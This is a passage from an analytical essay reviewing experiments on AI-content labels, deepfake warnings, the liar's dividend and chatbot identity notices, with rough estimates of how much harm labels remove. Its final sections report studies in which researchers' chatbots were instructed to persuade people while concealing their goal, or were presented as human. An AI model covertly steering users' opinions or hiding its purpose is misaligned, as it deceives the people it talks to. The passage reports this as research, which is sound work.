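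This also makes the drop in belief hard to interpret. Someone can accept that a picture is AI-made and still think that the event it shows took place, perhaps because the caption sounds plausible. Belief in the claim could therefore drop only slightly even if nearly everyone believed the label. To estimate b, researchers would have to ask participants whether they thought the picture was a real photograph. Wittenberg and colleagues came closer in their second experiment, which asked how credible the image itself was. The labels had a larger average effect on those ratings (0.34 standard deviations) than on ratings of the claim (0.25).

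Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a process-based label, which states that content is artificial. This makes practical sense because a company knows whether its own system produced a picture but often cannot know whether a caption somebody adds later will be true. However, this kind of wording was the least effective against misleading pictures, and the law requires it on accurate ones too.

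### True headlines lose credibility

Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants only misleading pictures, so they could not test whether labels affect true and false content alike. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with news headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. In their first experiment, 1,976 American participants each saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had rewritten half of the headlines, and journalists or other people had written the rest. Depending on the group, the AI label appeared on all of the AI headlines, on half of them, or on half of the AI headlines and half of the human ones. Another group saw no AI labels, but saw a "False" label on every false headline.

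When the label appeared on every AI headline, ratings of accuracy and willingness to share fell by an average of 0.17 points on a six-point scale. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and ratings fell just as much for human-written headlines mislabeled as AI. Overall, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and the "False" label lowered them by 9.33, so participants did not treat the two as equivalent.

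A label that lowers the accuracy ratings of true and false headlines equally does not help readers tell them apart. Participants in the control group rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and if both ratings fall by 0.17 points, the gap is still 1.32. Readers become slightly more sceptical, which helps where most AI content is false but hurts where most of it is true.

In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi tested why the label had this effect. One group read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and used AI to polish the style, another that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label reduced ratings significantly only in the third group and among participants who were given no definition.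 People who see an unexplained AI label apparently assume that no human was involved. A label that said what the AI had done would avoid much of the drop in ratings, but it would be longer, and many viewers already overlook short labels.

One experiment suggests a worse outcome, that AI labels can make false posts more credible. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight short science posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by ChatGPT in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were correct and four repeated rumours that Chinese scientists had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice saying that it had been detected as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of the correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised that of the false ones.

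Lin and Zhang suggest that many people see machines as objective, which would help a false claim that sounds factual, but also as cold, which would hurt a careful explanation. They add that attitudes to AI are more positive in China than in the West. Their account fits the results for one of the two topics, where the false posts gained less among participants with more negative attitudes to AI.

The red notice may simply have made people less sure of their own judgement. Their answers would then drift towards the middle of the scale from both ends, which would produce the same result, because the researchers had picked false posts that a test group found unconvincing, with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5, and correct posts that rated above 3.5. They also told participants in advance that some of the posts were wrong, and they used only eight posts. Altay and Gilardi had more participants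 and more items, and found that labels lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike, so for now their result deserves more weight. Lin and Zhang's finding is still a reason to repeat the experiment outside the United States and Britain, with false posts that people find convincing.

### Unlabelled falsehoods gain credibility

When some false posts carry a warning, readers may conclude that the other posts have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2019) named this effect and showed that it can follow from sensible reasoning. Suppose half of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers put warnings on 20 of the 50 false ones. Of the 80 headlines left unmarked, 50 are true. A reader who knows this should raise her estimate that an unmarked headline is true from 50% to 62.5%. That estimate is right for unmarked headlines overall, but it also gives her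 more reason to believe the 30 false ones that the checkers missed.

In the first study, with 5,271 participants, warnings modestly reduced belief in the false headlines that carried them, but also made unmarked headlines seem more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. A second study asked 1,568 participants which headlines they would consider sharing. According to SciTechDaily, when no stories had warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some stories had warnings, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the false stories with a warning and 36.2% of those without one.

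These figures allow a rough estimate of how many false stories need a warning before warnings reduce the total shared. If a share c of false stories carry one, participants would share 16.1 × c + 36.2 × (1 − c) per cent of all false stories, which is below the original 29.8% once c is greater than about 0.32. Warnings on a third of false stories would therefore leave the total about the same, and warnings on a tenth would increase it. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for low coverage, since readers who rarely see a warning have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. When Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified, readers could no longer assume that an unmarked headline had passed a check, and the effect disappeared.

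AI labels may not have this side effect. In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labels on some headlines did not significantly change the ratings of the others, probably because the absence of an AI label suggests only that a person wrote the headline, which most readers assume anyway. Pictures could be different, because people may take an unlabelled picture for a photograph, and a photograph is evidence in a way that a human-written headline is not. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because each of their participants saw only one post.

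### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Axios that he worries more about the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, than about voters falling for AI-made content (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026).

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) describes five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 Americans, on whether politicians benefit from dismissing scandals as misinformation. Participants read or watched a report in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, either by pointing out how hard it has become to know what is true or by accusing opponents of a smear. The denials reduced opposition to the politician when the story was written. In one experiment,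 44% of those who read only about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. For scandals on video, the researchers mostly found no benefit.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) got a different result for video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement, invented for the study, in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

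That is a large difference, but much of it may not be a liar's dividend. An apology for being drunk at work is a confession, so it may lower a politician's rating more than silence would. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video scandals with no response, which is a fairer test of whether lying helps. Grohmann and colleagues found that the false claim made participants more inclined to think the footage was manipulated, but in their analysis this change accounts for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. The rest presumably came from other differences between an apology and a denial.

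Both sets of experiments took place before most people had seen many convincing AI videos, so denials may work better now. AI labels are a poor defence against denials because a genuine recording has no AI label. A provenance record showing which camera took the footage, and when, would be more useful to a journalist trying to prove it is real.

### Disclaimers in political advertisements

Labels on political advertisements seem to hurt the candidate who uses them. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, led by Scott Brennen, tested the notices that about two dozen US states required. Brennen describes the experiment in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). About a thousand participants watched two advertisements for invented candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. Engadget's *Viewers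 don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that viewers who saw a disclaimer found the promoted candidate less trustworthy and less appealing.

The penalty was most striking for attack ads. Brennen, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, says that viewers rated the candidate under attack as more trustworthy and more appealing than the one who had made the ad. This supports the idea that labels might deter campaigns from publishing fakes of their opponents. But the attack may still have damaged its target, who could have been rated higher than the attacker and still lower than a candidate nobody attacked.

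Disclosure notices can hurt careful campaigns as well as deceptive ones. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, made two versions of an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate, one of which used AI for his voice and facial expressions. Each ran with and without the notice "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval dropped sharply when the notice appeared, even in the version made without AI. Notices in large type reduced trust, while many viewers did not notice those in small type. The consultants have an interest in lighter rules, and the report gives no sample size, but their result agrees with Altay and Gilardi's finding that a mistaken AI label also reduces a headline's credibility.

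A campaign that can choose will therefore either avoid AI or use it without disclosing it. Some legislators hope for the first outcome. The second defeats the purpose of the label, and it is most tempting for a campaign that wants to deceive voters and does not expect to be caught. Viewers' dislike of AI gives candidates another reason to hesitate to use it. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that the Texas politician Ken Paxton had perhaps taken an unnecessary risk by using AI in an advertisement instead of relying on the quotes in it.

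### Viewers' beliefs and the person in the picture

Nearly all of these experiments ask viewers what they believe and what they would share. The pictures in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments included religious leaders, celebrities and politicians, but participants judged the claims in the posts, not the people. The studies of political advertisements did ask for opinions of the candidates, but the candidates were fictional, so the studies could not measure harm to them. The experiments therefore provide evidence about noticing (n) and belief (b), but very little about d, the fraction of an injury that disappears when viewers know the truth. Measuring d for the person depicted would require asking her about the injury, or observing how people treat her after they have seen a picture they know is fake.

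The results on sharing are relevant to harms that remain even when viewers know a picture is fake, because those harms may grow with the number of people who see it. Wittenberg and colleagues' plain AI label reduced belief but left people about as willing to share the picture. If that held for a sexual deepfake, roughly as many people would see the woman in it, though fewer would think it was real. Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to forward a picture of that kind, however, and what people say in a survey about sharing is only a rough guide to what they do. A stronger warning might not help her much either. People who forward a fake nude for its content do not need it to be real, so calling it "misleading" gives them little reason to stop.

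## Experiments with deepfake videos that viewers know are fake

Most experiments with labelled posts asked participants whether they believed a claim. Researchers who want to measure what a known fake does to someone's reputation have to show viewers a fabricated recording of that person, tell them it is fabricated, and then ask what they think of the person. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The second allows a rough estimate of d, the share of a harm that disappears once viewers know the truth.

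### A fabricated confession

The first two experiments used a one-minute video about John Carter, a fictional local government official. In the video, a hidden camera appears to record him in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky filmed an actor performing the script, then made the deepfake by swapping another actor's face onto his. They made their own video because most earlier studies had used a satirical deepfake that participants might already have seen.

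They also made a control clip from the real video, in which noise from a slot machine drowns out the incriminating words. Viewers of this clip see a man talking in a bar but don't hear him confess, so their opinion of Carter is the baseline. Earlier studies of deepfake warnings had compared warned and unwarned viewers of the same fake. That comparison can show that a warning helps, but not how much damage remains.

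Some participants first read a *specific* warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a *generic* warning that only asked them to be aware that deepfakes exist. Both warnings included a short explanation of what a deepfake is. After the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The sensible answer for someone with no evidence is 0. Participants then rated on the same scale whether the video was a deepfake, and explained both answers in their own words.

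In the first experiment, 75 Americans watched the deepfake after the specific warning and 100 watched the control clip. The average guilt rating was 0.87 among the warned viewers and −0.40 in the control group. Warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for a public position. Fifty-two of the 75 warned viewers said the video was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. More than half of these 52 still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

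The second experiment added viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning, and others who saw the real video.

| Video and warning | People | Guilt rating | Found him guilty because of the video | Rating of the video as a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control clip | 48 | −0.29 | 10.4% | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 37 | 2.14 | 86.5% | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 40 | 0.73 | 62.5% | 0.18 |
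| Deepfake, specific warning | 34 | 0.62 | 47.1% | 1.88 |
| Real video, no warning | 39 | 2.18 | 89.7% | 0.33 |
| Real video, generic warning | 39 | 1.49 | 82.1% | −0.18 |
| Real video, specific warning (false) | 38 | 1.29 | 65.8% | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the real video, and viewers were no more likely to suspect it than the real one. The specific warning convinced most viewers that the deepfake was fake and lowered their guilt ratings considerably, but the ratings stayed well above the control group's.

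Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment used British participants and an almost entirely different video, in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, tells her followers that she has eaten meat. An AI system generated the deepfake from a three-minute recording of an actress telling an unrelated story. Among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5% believed, because of the video, that somebody had seen Palmer eating a burger, compared with 56.0% of those who received the specific warning. The 30 warned viewers who accepted that the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.67, still on the guilty side of zero. This experiment had no control clip, so it cannot show how much of the damage remained. Zero cannot safely serve as the baseline, because people who had heard no confession might well assume that a vegan influencer does not eat burgers.

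### The dependence share of a confession

The unwarned deepfake raised Carter's guilt rating from −0.29, the control group's average, to 2.14. The specific warning brought it back down to 0.62. The share of the video's effect that the warning removed is therefore

**(2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29) = 1.52 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 0.63**

About 63% of the damage disappeared and 37% remained. This figure equals d only if everyone noticed and believed the warning. Nearly everyone probably noticed it, since it appeared just before the video, but only 28 of the 34 people who read it said the video was a deepfake.

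Clark and Lewandowsky also report results for the 47 people who read either kind of warning before watching the deepfake and said that the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.43, which leaves 30% of the damage and suggests that d is about 0.7. The estimate is lower when it is based on the share of people who found Carter guilty because of the video. That share was 86.5% without a warning, 44.7% among these 47 people and 10.4% in the control group, so knowing that the video was fake removed about 55% of the effect.

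The 63% was calculated from small groups, with 34 to 48 people in each condition. Its 95% confidence interval, estimated from the published test statistics, is roughly 35% to 90%. The first experiment suggests that the true figure is at least as likely to be in the lower half of this range as in the upper half. That experiment used the same deepfake but had no unwarned group. If unwarned viewers had again given an average of 2.14, the specific warning would have removed only half of the damage.

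For a fabricated confession, d is probably between a half and three quarters. A label on such a video is therefore worth having, and far more useful than a label on a sexual deepfake, for which d was stipulated to be 0.05. But the experimental conditions favored the warning. If labels appeared on 60% of such videos and viewers noticed 70% of those labels, as in the earlier illustration, a warning that removes 63% of the damage when everyone sees it would remove about 26% overall.

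### Were viewers answering within the story?

Participants knew, or could easily guess, that researchers had invented John Carter, which makes their answers harder to interpret. A viewer of *The Godfather* will say that Michael Corleone is guilty of murder even though she knows the film is fiction. A participant might have treated the Carter video in the same way, taking the word "deepfake" as a remark about how researchers had made the clip and answering according to the plot. If so, her answer would not be evidence of how she would judge a real official.

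Clark and Lewandowsky call this problem "nested fiction", because a fictional man appears in a fictional deepfake, and they concede that they cannot rule it out. They note that none of the participants' written explanations suggested confusion about the set-up, but this is only mildly reassuring. One participant wrote that Carter "admitted that he took the money". Someone would write that whether they had been taken in by a known fake or were simply following the story.

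Viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning were on average undecided about whether it was fake (0.27), yet they thought Carter was probably guilty (2.14). If they could not tell whether the confession was real, they should have been less sure of his guilt. Many of them may have been judging the story rather than the evidence. Or the possibility of a fake may not have occurred to them until the researchers asked about it, after they had rated his guilt.

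The 47 viewers counted as convinced that the video was fake seem to include some who only thought it might be, because Clark and Lewandowsky put "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" into a single category when they coded the written answers. A viewer who thinks a confession is only probably fake has good reason to suspect the man a little. Some of the remaining 30% could therefore be sensible caution, in which case d is higher than 0.7. A larger experiment could settle this by looking only at people who answered "definitely yes".

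These 47 people also selected themselves through their answers after watching the video, so they may have differed from the control group in ways that affected their guilt ratings. Sceptical people may be more willing both to accept that a video is fake and to withhold judgement about guilt, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. But some people tend to answer yes to any survey question, and they would have said both that the video was fake and that Carter was guilty, which would make the warning look less effective.

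The attention check may have introduced a bias. Viewers of the deepfake stayed in the sample only if they could say where Carter had hidden the money, which he reveals in the last few seconds. Someone who read the warning, decided the video was worthless and stopped listening would have failed the check, even though the warning had worked as intended. In the first experiment, 47 of 222 people dropped out or failed the check, and the warned group ended up a quarter smaller than the control group. If the two groups started at about the same size, most of the lost participants had read the warning. Including them would probably have lowered the guilt ratings.

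Given these objections, 37% is more likely too high than too low as an estimate of the damage that remains when viewers believe a warning. The true figure is still unlikely to be zero, because experiments with larger samples and with real politicians have produced similar results.

### Generic and specific warnings

In the second experiment, the generic warning lowered Carter's guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73, almost as far as the specific warning did, even though it did not make viewers any more likely to think that the video was a deepfake. It also lowered the rating among people who had watched the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49.

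The generic warning seems to have made people cautious about video in general. If it removed 58% of this video's effect without correcting anyone's belief about the video, some of the specific warning's 63% reduction may also have come from general caution. Someone who reads a hundred specific labels a week might lose that caution and be left with only the information in each label.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, had already found that telling people about deepfakes made them distrust real videos without making them harder to deceive. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings. A specific warning has the same drawback when it is wrong. A false warning on the real confession reduced Carter's guilt rating by 0.89 points, an effect that could help guilty politicians who dismiss real footage as fake (the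 "liar's dividend"). In the third experiment, however, the false warning had no clear effect, perhaps because viewers could see that the real Amelia Palmer video looked natural.

A generic warning may still be useful alongside something more informative. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with a misleading article written by AI, in which some participants were told in advance that generative AI makes errors. The warning alone did not reduce the article's influence, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence.

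### A fake witness

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, the person in the video incriminates himself. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a fake witness who accuses somebody else. The researchers recruited 1,250 people in Britain for each experiment, about 250 per group, which makes their results much more precise than Clark and Lewandowsky's.

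Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run that put a woman in hospital. It included a statement by Christian Whittaker, a local politician, who complained about the state of the roads and promised that the driver would be punished. Most participants then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw the car and that Whittaker was driving. The control group read only the briefing. Some viewers first read a warning that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was probably untrue.

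That wording removes some of the ambiguity in the Carter experiments, because it tells viewers what to conclude about the accusation as well as how the video was made. Warned viewers still gave Whittaker higher guilt scores than the control group did, though lower than unwarned viewers did.

The published test statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them, imply that the warning removed roughly 40% of the video's effect on guilt scores in the first experiment. This is a lower bound for d, since some viewers presumably doubted the warning, which said only that the content was "likely" to be false.

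Spearing and colleagues tested whether a warning works better when viewers have another reason to distrust the speaker. In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because listeners often find speakers with foreign accents less credible. Contrary to their expectations, the Indian-accented witness did more damage to Whittaker, and viewers were less likely to think the witness was fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British listeners notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily when it has their own accent.

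The second experiment used the British-accented video and added a voiceover that introduced the witness. Some viewers heard that she was a respected local doctor, while others heard that she was a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers judged Whittaker more favourably when his accuser had a criminal record, but the warning helped him less in that case. The same kind of calculation suggests that the warning removed about a third of the video's effect when the witness was a doctor and about a fifth when she was a fraudster. Viewers who already distrusted the witness had less to learn from the warning. Spearing and colleagues report that the fraudster's accusation, even with a warning, still had about half the effect of the doctor's accusation without one.

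It is odd that a witness's character mattered to people who had just read that she was probably an AI fabrication, since a fake doctor and a fake fraudster are equally bad evidence. Either many participants did not fully accept the warning, or they were again partly judging the story as fiction rather than as evidence.

Spearing and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the continued influence effect. The briefing describes a crime with no culprit, and Whittaker is the only suspect named. Someone who dismisses the video has no explanation for the accident, so the accusation remains tempting. This would also explain why their warning had less effect than the one in the Carter experiment, where viewers learned of the crime only from the video. If they are right, the result applies best to deepfakes about real events that the public wants explained, such as a fake recording of a minister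 after an unsolved leak.

Warned viewers also trusted the voiceover less, although the warning was not about it. Labelling a deepfake may therefore reduce trust in accurate commentary that appears next to it, for example when a news programme shows the deepfake to debunk it.

### Fakes of real politicians

Fakes of well-known politicians avoid the problem of nested fiction, because viewers already have opinions about the person they are rating. The experiment that Petrova reported used a fake of Nancy Pelosi. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) published it in *Communication Research* as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*.

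In 2021, researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Americans in the deepfake groups saw a fake video of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants in the deepfake groups saw one of Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. Both videos contradicted the politicians' known positions, and viewers in both countries found them much less believable than genuine speeches. Opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, most of all among people who had liked them beforehand.

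Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check right after the video. According to Petrova, the fact-check made people believe the footage even less but did not repair either politician's reputation. A media literacy warning before the video, with tips on spotting false news, had almost no effect. Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her but did not find the video any more believable.

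This is the best evidence that a deepfake can damage a real person's reputation through something other than viewers' belief in it. If the damage had come from viewers who were taken in, a fact-check that reduced belief should have undone some of it. The results fit well with Harris's idea of associations that fall short of belief, as does the finding that watching the video twice hurt Pelosi more without convincing anyone.

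Participants answered further surveys two days later and again three days after that, and by the end of the week most of their bad feeling toward the politicians had gone. A fake released on the eve of an election might still lose a candidate votes, but one released a month earlier probably would not, unless it kept circulating. The videos changed viewers' opinions of the politicians but not of the riot or immigration.

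*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,187 American and Dutch participants, tested deepfakes of a prominent Democratic politician. Participants found a plausible fake much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones hurt the politician more. This does not prove that a fake does as much harm when viewers disbelieve it, since an implausible fake usually attributes something worse to its target. A few viewers who believe an outrageous remark may lower the politician's average rating more than many who believe a mildly embarrassing one.

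*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports results more favourable to corrections. Its 2,085 participants were shown fabricated evidence of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal involving an innocent politician. The fake videos worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions towards the politician, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. On this evidence, d could be close to 1.

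Dan's result is hard to reconcile with the failure of the fact-checks on Pelosi and Buma. One possible reason is that Dan's scandals were more plausible than a left-wing leader praising the Capitol rioters, so more of the damage came from deception and the fact-check had more to correct. A fact-check also gives viewers more information than a label does. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that corrections often eliminate the effect of false accusations on what people think of someone, and they were somewhat surprised that their own warning did not. However, they asked who had committed a crime, and people may find it harder to stop suspecting someone when there is no other suspect than to stop disliking him.

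In Dan's experiment, written versions of the same scandals did no substantial damage to the politician, but videos did, whether or not they were made with AI. Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people believe deepfakes about as often as they believe false claims in text or audio. The two findings are compatible if video adds little to people's belief in a story but a lot to the impression it leaves.

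### Remembering which videos were fake

A label can protect a reputation in the long run only if people remember it. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested whether people remember such labels. Between 2021 and 2023, 204 participants, most of them young, each watched 51 short clips of Joe Biden, a little over half of them deepfakes, with the words "actual video" or "Deepfake" underneath. After a series of questionnaires, they read the statements from the clips and tried to recall how each one had been labelled.

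Participants correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips. They more often mistook a real statement for a fake than the reverse, which is the safer error for Biden's reputation but not for the public's knowledge of what he had said. People who disliked Biden remembered the deepfakes better. Tenhundfeld and colleagues think this is because people listen more critically to someone they distrust.

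Participants may have earned these scores partly by guessing, not just by remembering the labels. Some of the fake statements were outlandish, such as Biden saying that he would rename the White House to make it more politically correct, and participants could have guessed that he never said this. Those who found the fake statements more believable did worse. No group saw the clips without labels, so the experiment cannot separate remembering from guessing. It also tested people within a single session, so it does not show what they would remember a month later.

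The ratings of Biden himself are perhaps more informative. In the fakes, he says that politicians sometimes have to lie to get elected and that he chose Kamala Harris only to win Black votes. Viewers watched more than two dozen labelled fakes in one sitting, yet their average rating of how much they liked him went from 3.68 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. That difference could easily be chance, but any average fall would have to be very small.

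That contrasts with the damage a single video did to Pelosi, but differences in design could explain why. The Biden clips lasted between 2 and 14 seconds, and many were genuine. Everyone rated him twice within the same session, and people tend to repeat an answer they have just given. Without an unlabelled group, nobody knows whether the fakes would have hurt him even without labels. The experiment does rule out the idea that known fakes always damage someone's reputation.

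### A damaged reputation and the person who has it

An average rating on a seven-point scale does not directly measure harm, because a damaged reputation hurts someone through other people's decisions. Suppose a real official faces ten colleagues after a fake confession like Carter's. Going by the second experiment, about nine would think him guilty because of the video if nobody had warned them, and about five if somebody had. The warning could save his job if dismissal required a clear majority. It would help him much less if he needed the trust of all ten, or if he were a candidate in an election decided by a few per cent of voters.

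He also has to live with not knowing which five colleagues still think he did it, and with the memory of watching himself confess to something he never did. The researchers could not measure this. Carter, Palmer and Whittaker are fictional, and the researchers who used Pelosi, Buma and Biden asked viewers for their opinions but did not ask the politicians.

For the same reason, the 63% figure is a poor guide to sexual deepfakes, whose harm depends far less on viewers believing a claim.

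## Experiments with chatbots that say they are AI

A fake confession persuades viewers because they think it is a recording of a real event, and it loses much of its force once they learn it is fake. An argument for a policy should lose less when readers learn that an AI wrote it, because its facts and logic stay the same whoever the author is. Gallegos and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

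The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Most participants who saw a label (92.0%) believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. Persuasion differed by 0.11 points between participants who saw the AI label and those who saw no label.

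These figures allow a rough estimate of d, the share of an effect that disappears once people know the truth. Without a label, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it, so the label changed the minds of about 64 in every 100 readers about the author. The 95% confidence interval extends to a drop in persuasion of about two points. If the whole drop came from those 64 readers, the message would have moved each of them about three points less, roughly a third of its average effect. For this kind of message, d is probably between zero and a third, and the best estimate is close to zero.

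The wording may have softened the label's effect, since "expert AI model" praises the source as well as disclosing it. A plainer ChatGPT label tested by Wang and colleagues made an article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, older participants were about three points less persuaded by the "AI" expert than by the "human" one. All four messages in that study relied on evidence. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more if AI systems start writing personal, human-sounding appeals, which is plausible because the force of personal testimony depends on who gives it.

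### Chatbots that people take for human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's effect on people's beliefs did not depend significantly on whether they expected to talk to an AI or an "expert". The researchers asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject, and GPT-4o then argued against it in a short chat. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by about 5 for the other beliefs.

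The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% of participants later described their partner in words that clearly implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Doubts about the cover story would make any real difference between the groups look smaller, but excluding the participants who suspected an AI did not change the result.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. They expected an AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. Compared with a control group, participants who knew they were debating an AI lost 7.9 points of confidence in their theory. Those who thought they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a communication student, lost 13.8 points. On these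 figures, about 43% of the chatbot's influence depended on the false belief that it was human. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral.

That 43% is probably too high. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that their partner was human, which left 182. People the chat failed to persuade may have been quicker to voice such doubts. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would cut the group's average drop from about 12.9 points to 8.8, only a little above the AI group's 7.1. That is an extreme assumption, so some of the difference is probably real. Health is a more personal subject than most conspiracy theories, and Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have also grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

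In this case the influence was also good for people, since an honest AI-identity notice would have left more of them believing in a COVID-19 conspiracy. A high d is therefore a reason to expect a notice to have an effect, but that effect is not always desirable.

### A notice with no false belief to correct

Most people who open a chat window already know what they are talking to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults, run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Participants rated a policy, chatted with a bot for two to six rounds and rated the policy again. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for one of 60 positions, some left-leaning and some right-leaning. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and not to mention its goal.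 The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign that promoted the policy.

One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first spent at least ten seconds on a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which stated that their partner was a chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this above and below the chat. For the third group, the card added the highlighted warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The card also named the position the bot would defend, quoted the bot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and explained that the bot would use facts and expert opinions. The bot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt its behaviour to the notice.

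| Notice | Average shift towards the bot's position (100-point scale) | Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | Openly disagreed during the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI identity | 13.1 | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI identity, purpose and instructions | 6.3 | 99% | 15.5% |

The AI-identity notice made no detectable difference. Adjusted for participants' starting attitudes, the gap between the first two groups was 0.06 points, and an effect of more than about two points in either direction is unlikely. People who saw the notice felt as warmly towards the bot as those who did not, and found it no more manipulative. Of those who were shown the notice, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it.

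The notice failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone in the group without a notice realised this, and 29.5% of them remembered an AI label that had never appeared on their screens.

If a notice has no effect, the harm may not depend on deception, or people may already have known they were talking to an AI. Suppose that a chatbot moves people by 12 points if they think it is human and by 7 points if they know it is an AI. About 42% of its influence then depends on deception (d = 0.42). A notice would reduce the effect from 12 points to 7 for people who were fooled, but people who already knew would move by 7 points with or without it. An experiment on people who already know would therefore show no effect of the notice, whether d was 0.42 or 0.9. Gallegos and colleagues' experiment was more informative about d, because many of their readers were wrong about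 who the author was, learned the truth from the label and changed their views just as much.

The formula c × n × b × d gives the share of harm that a label removes if people would be mistaken without the label. For chatbots, it must also be multiplied by the share of users who would otherwise take the bot for a person. That share was at most 2% in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so the notice could have removed only about 2% of the persuasion, even if d had been 1 and every user had read and believed the notice.

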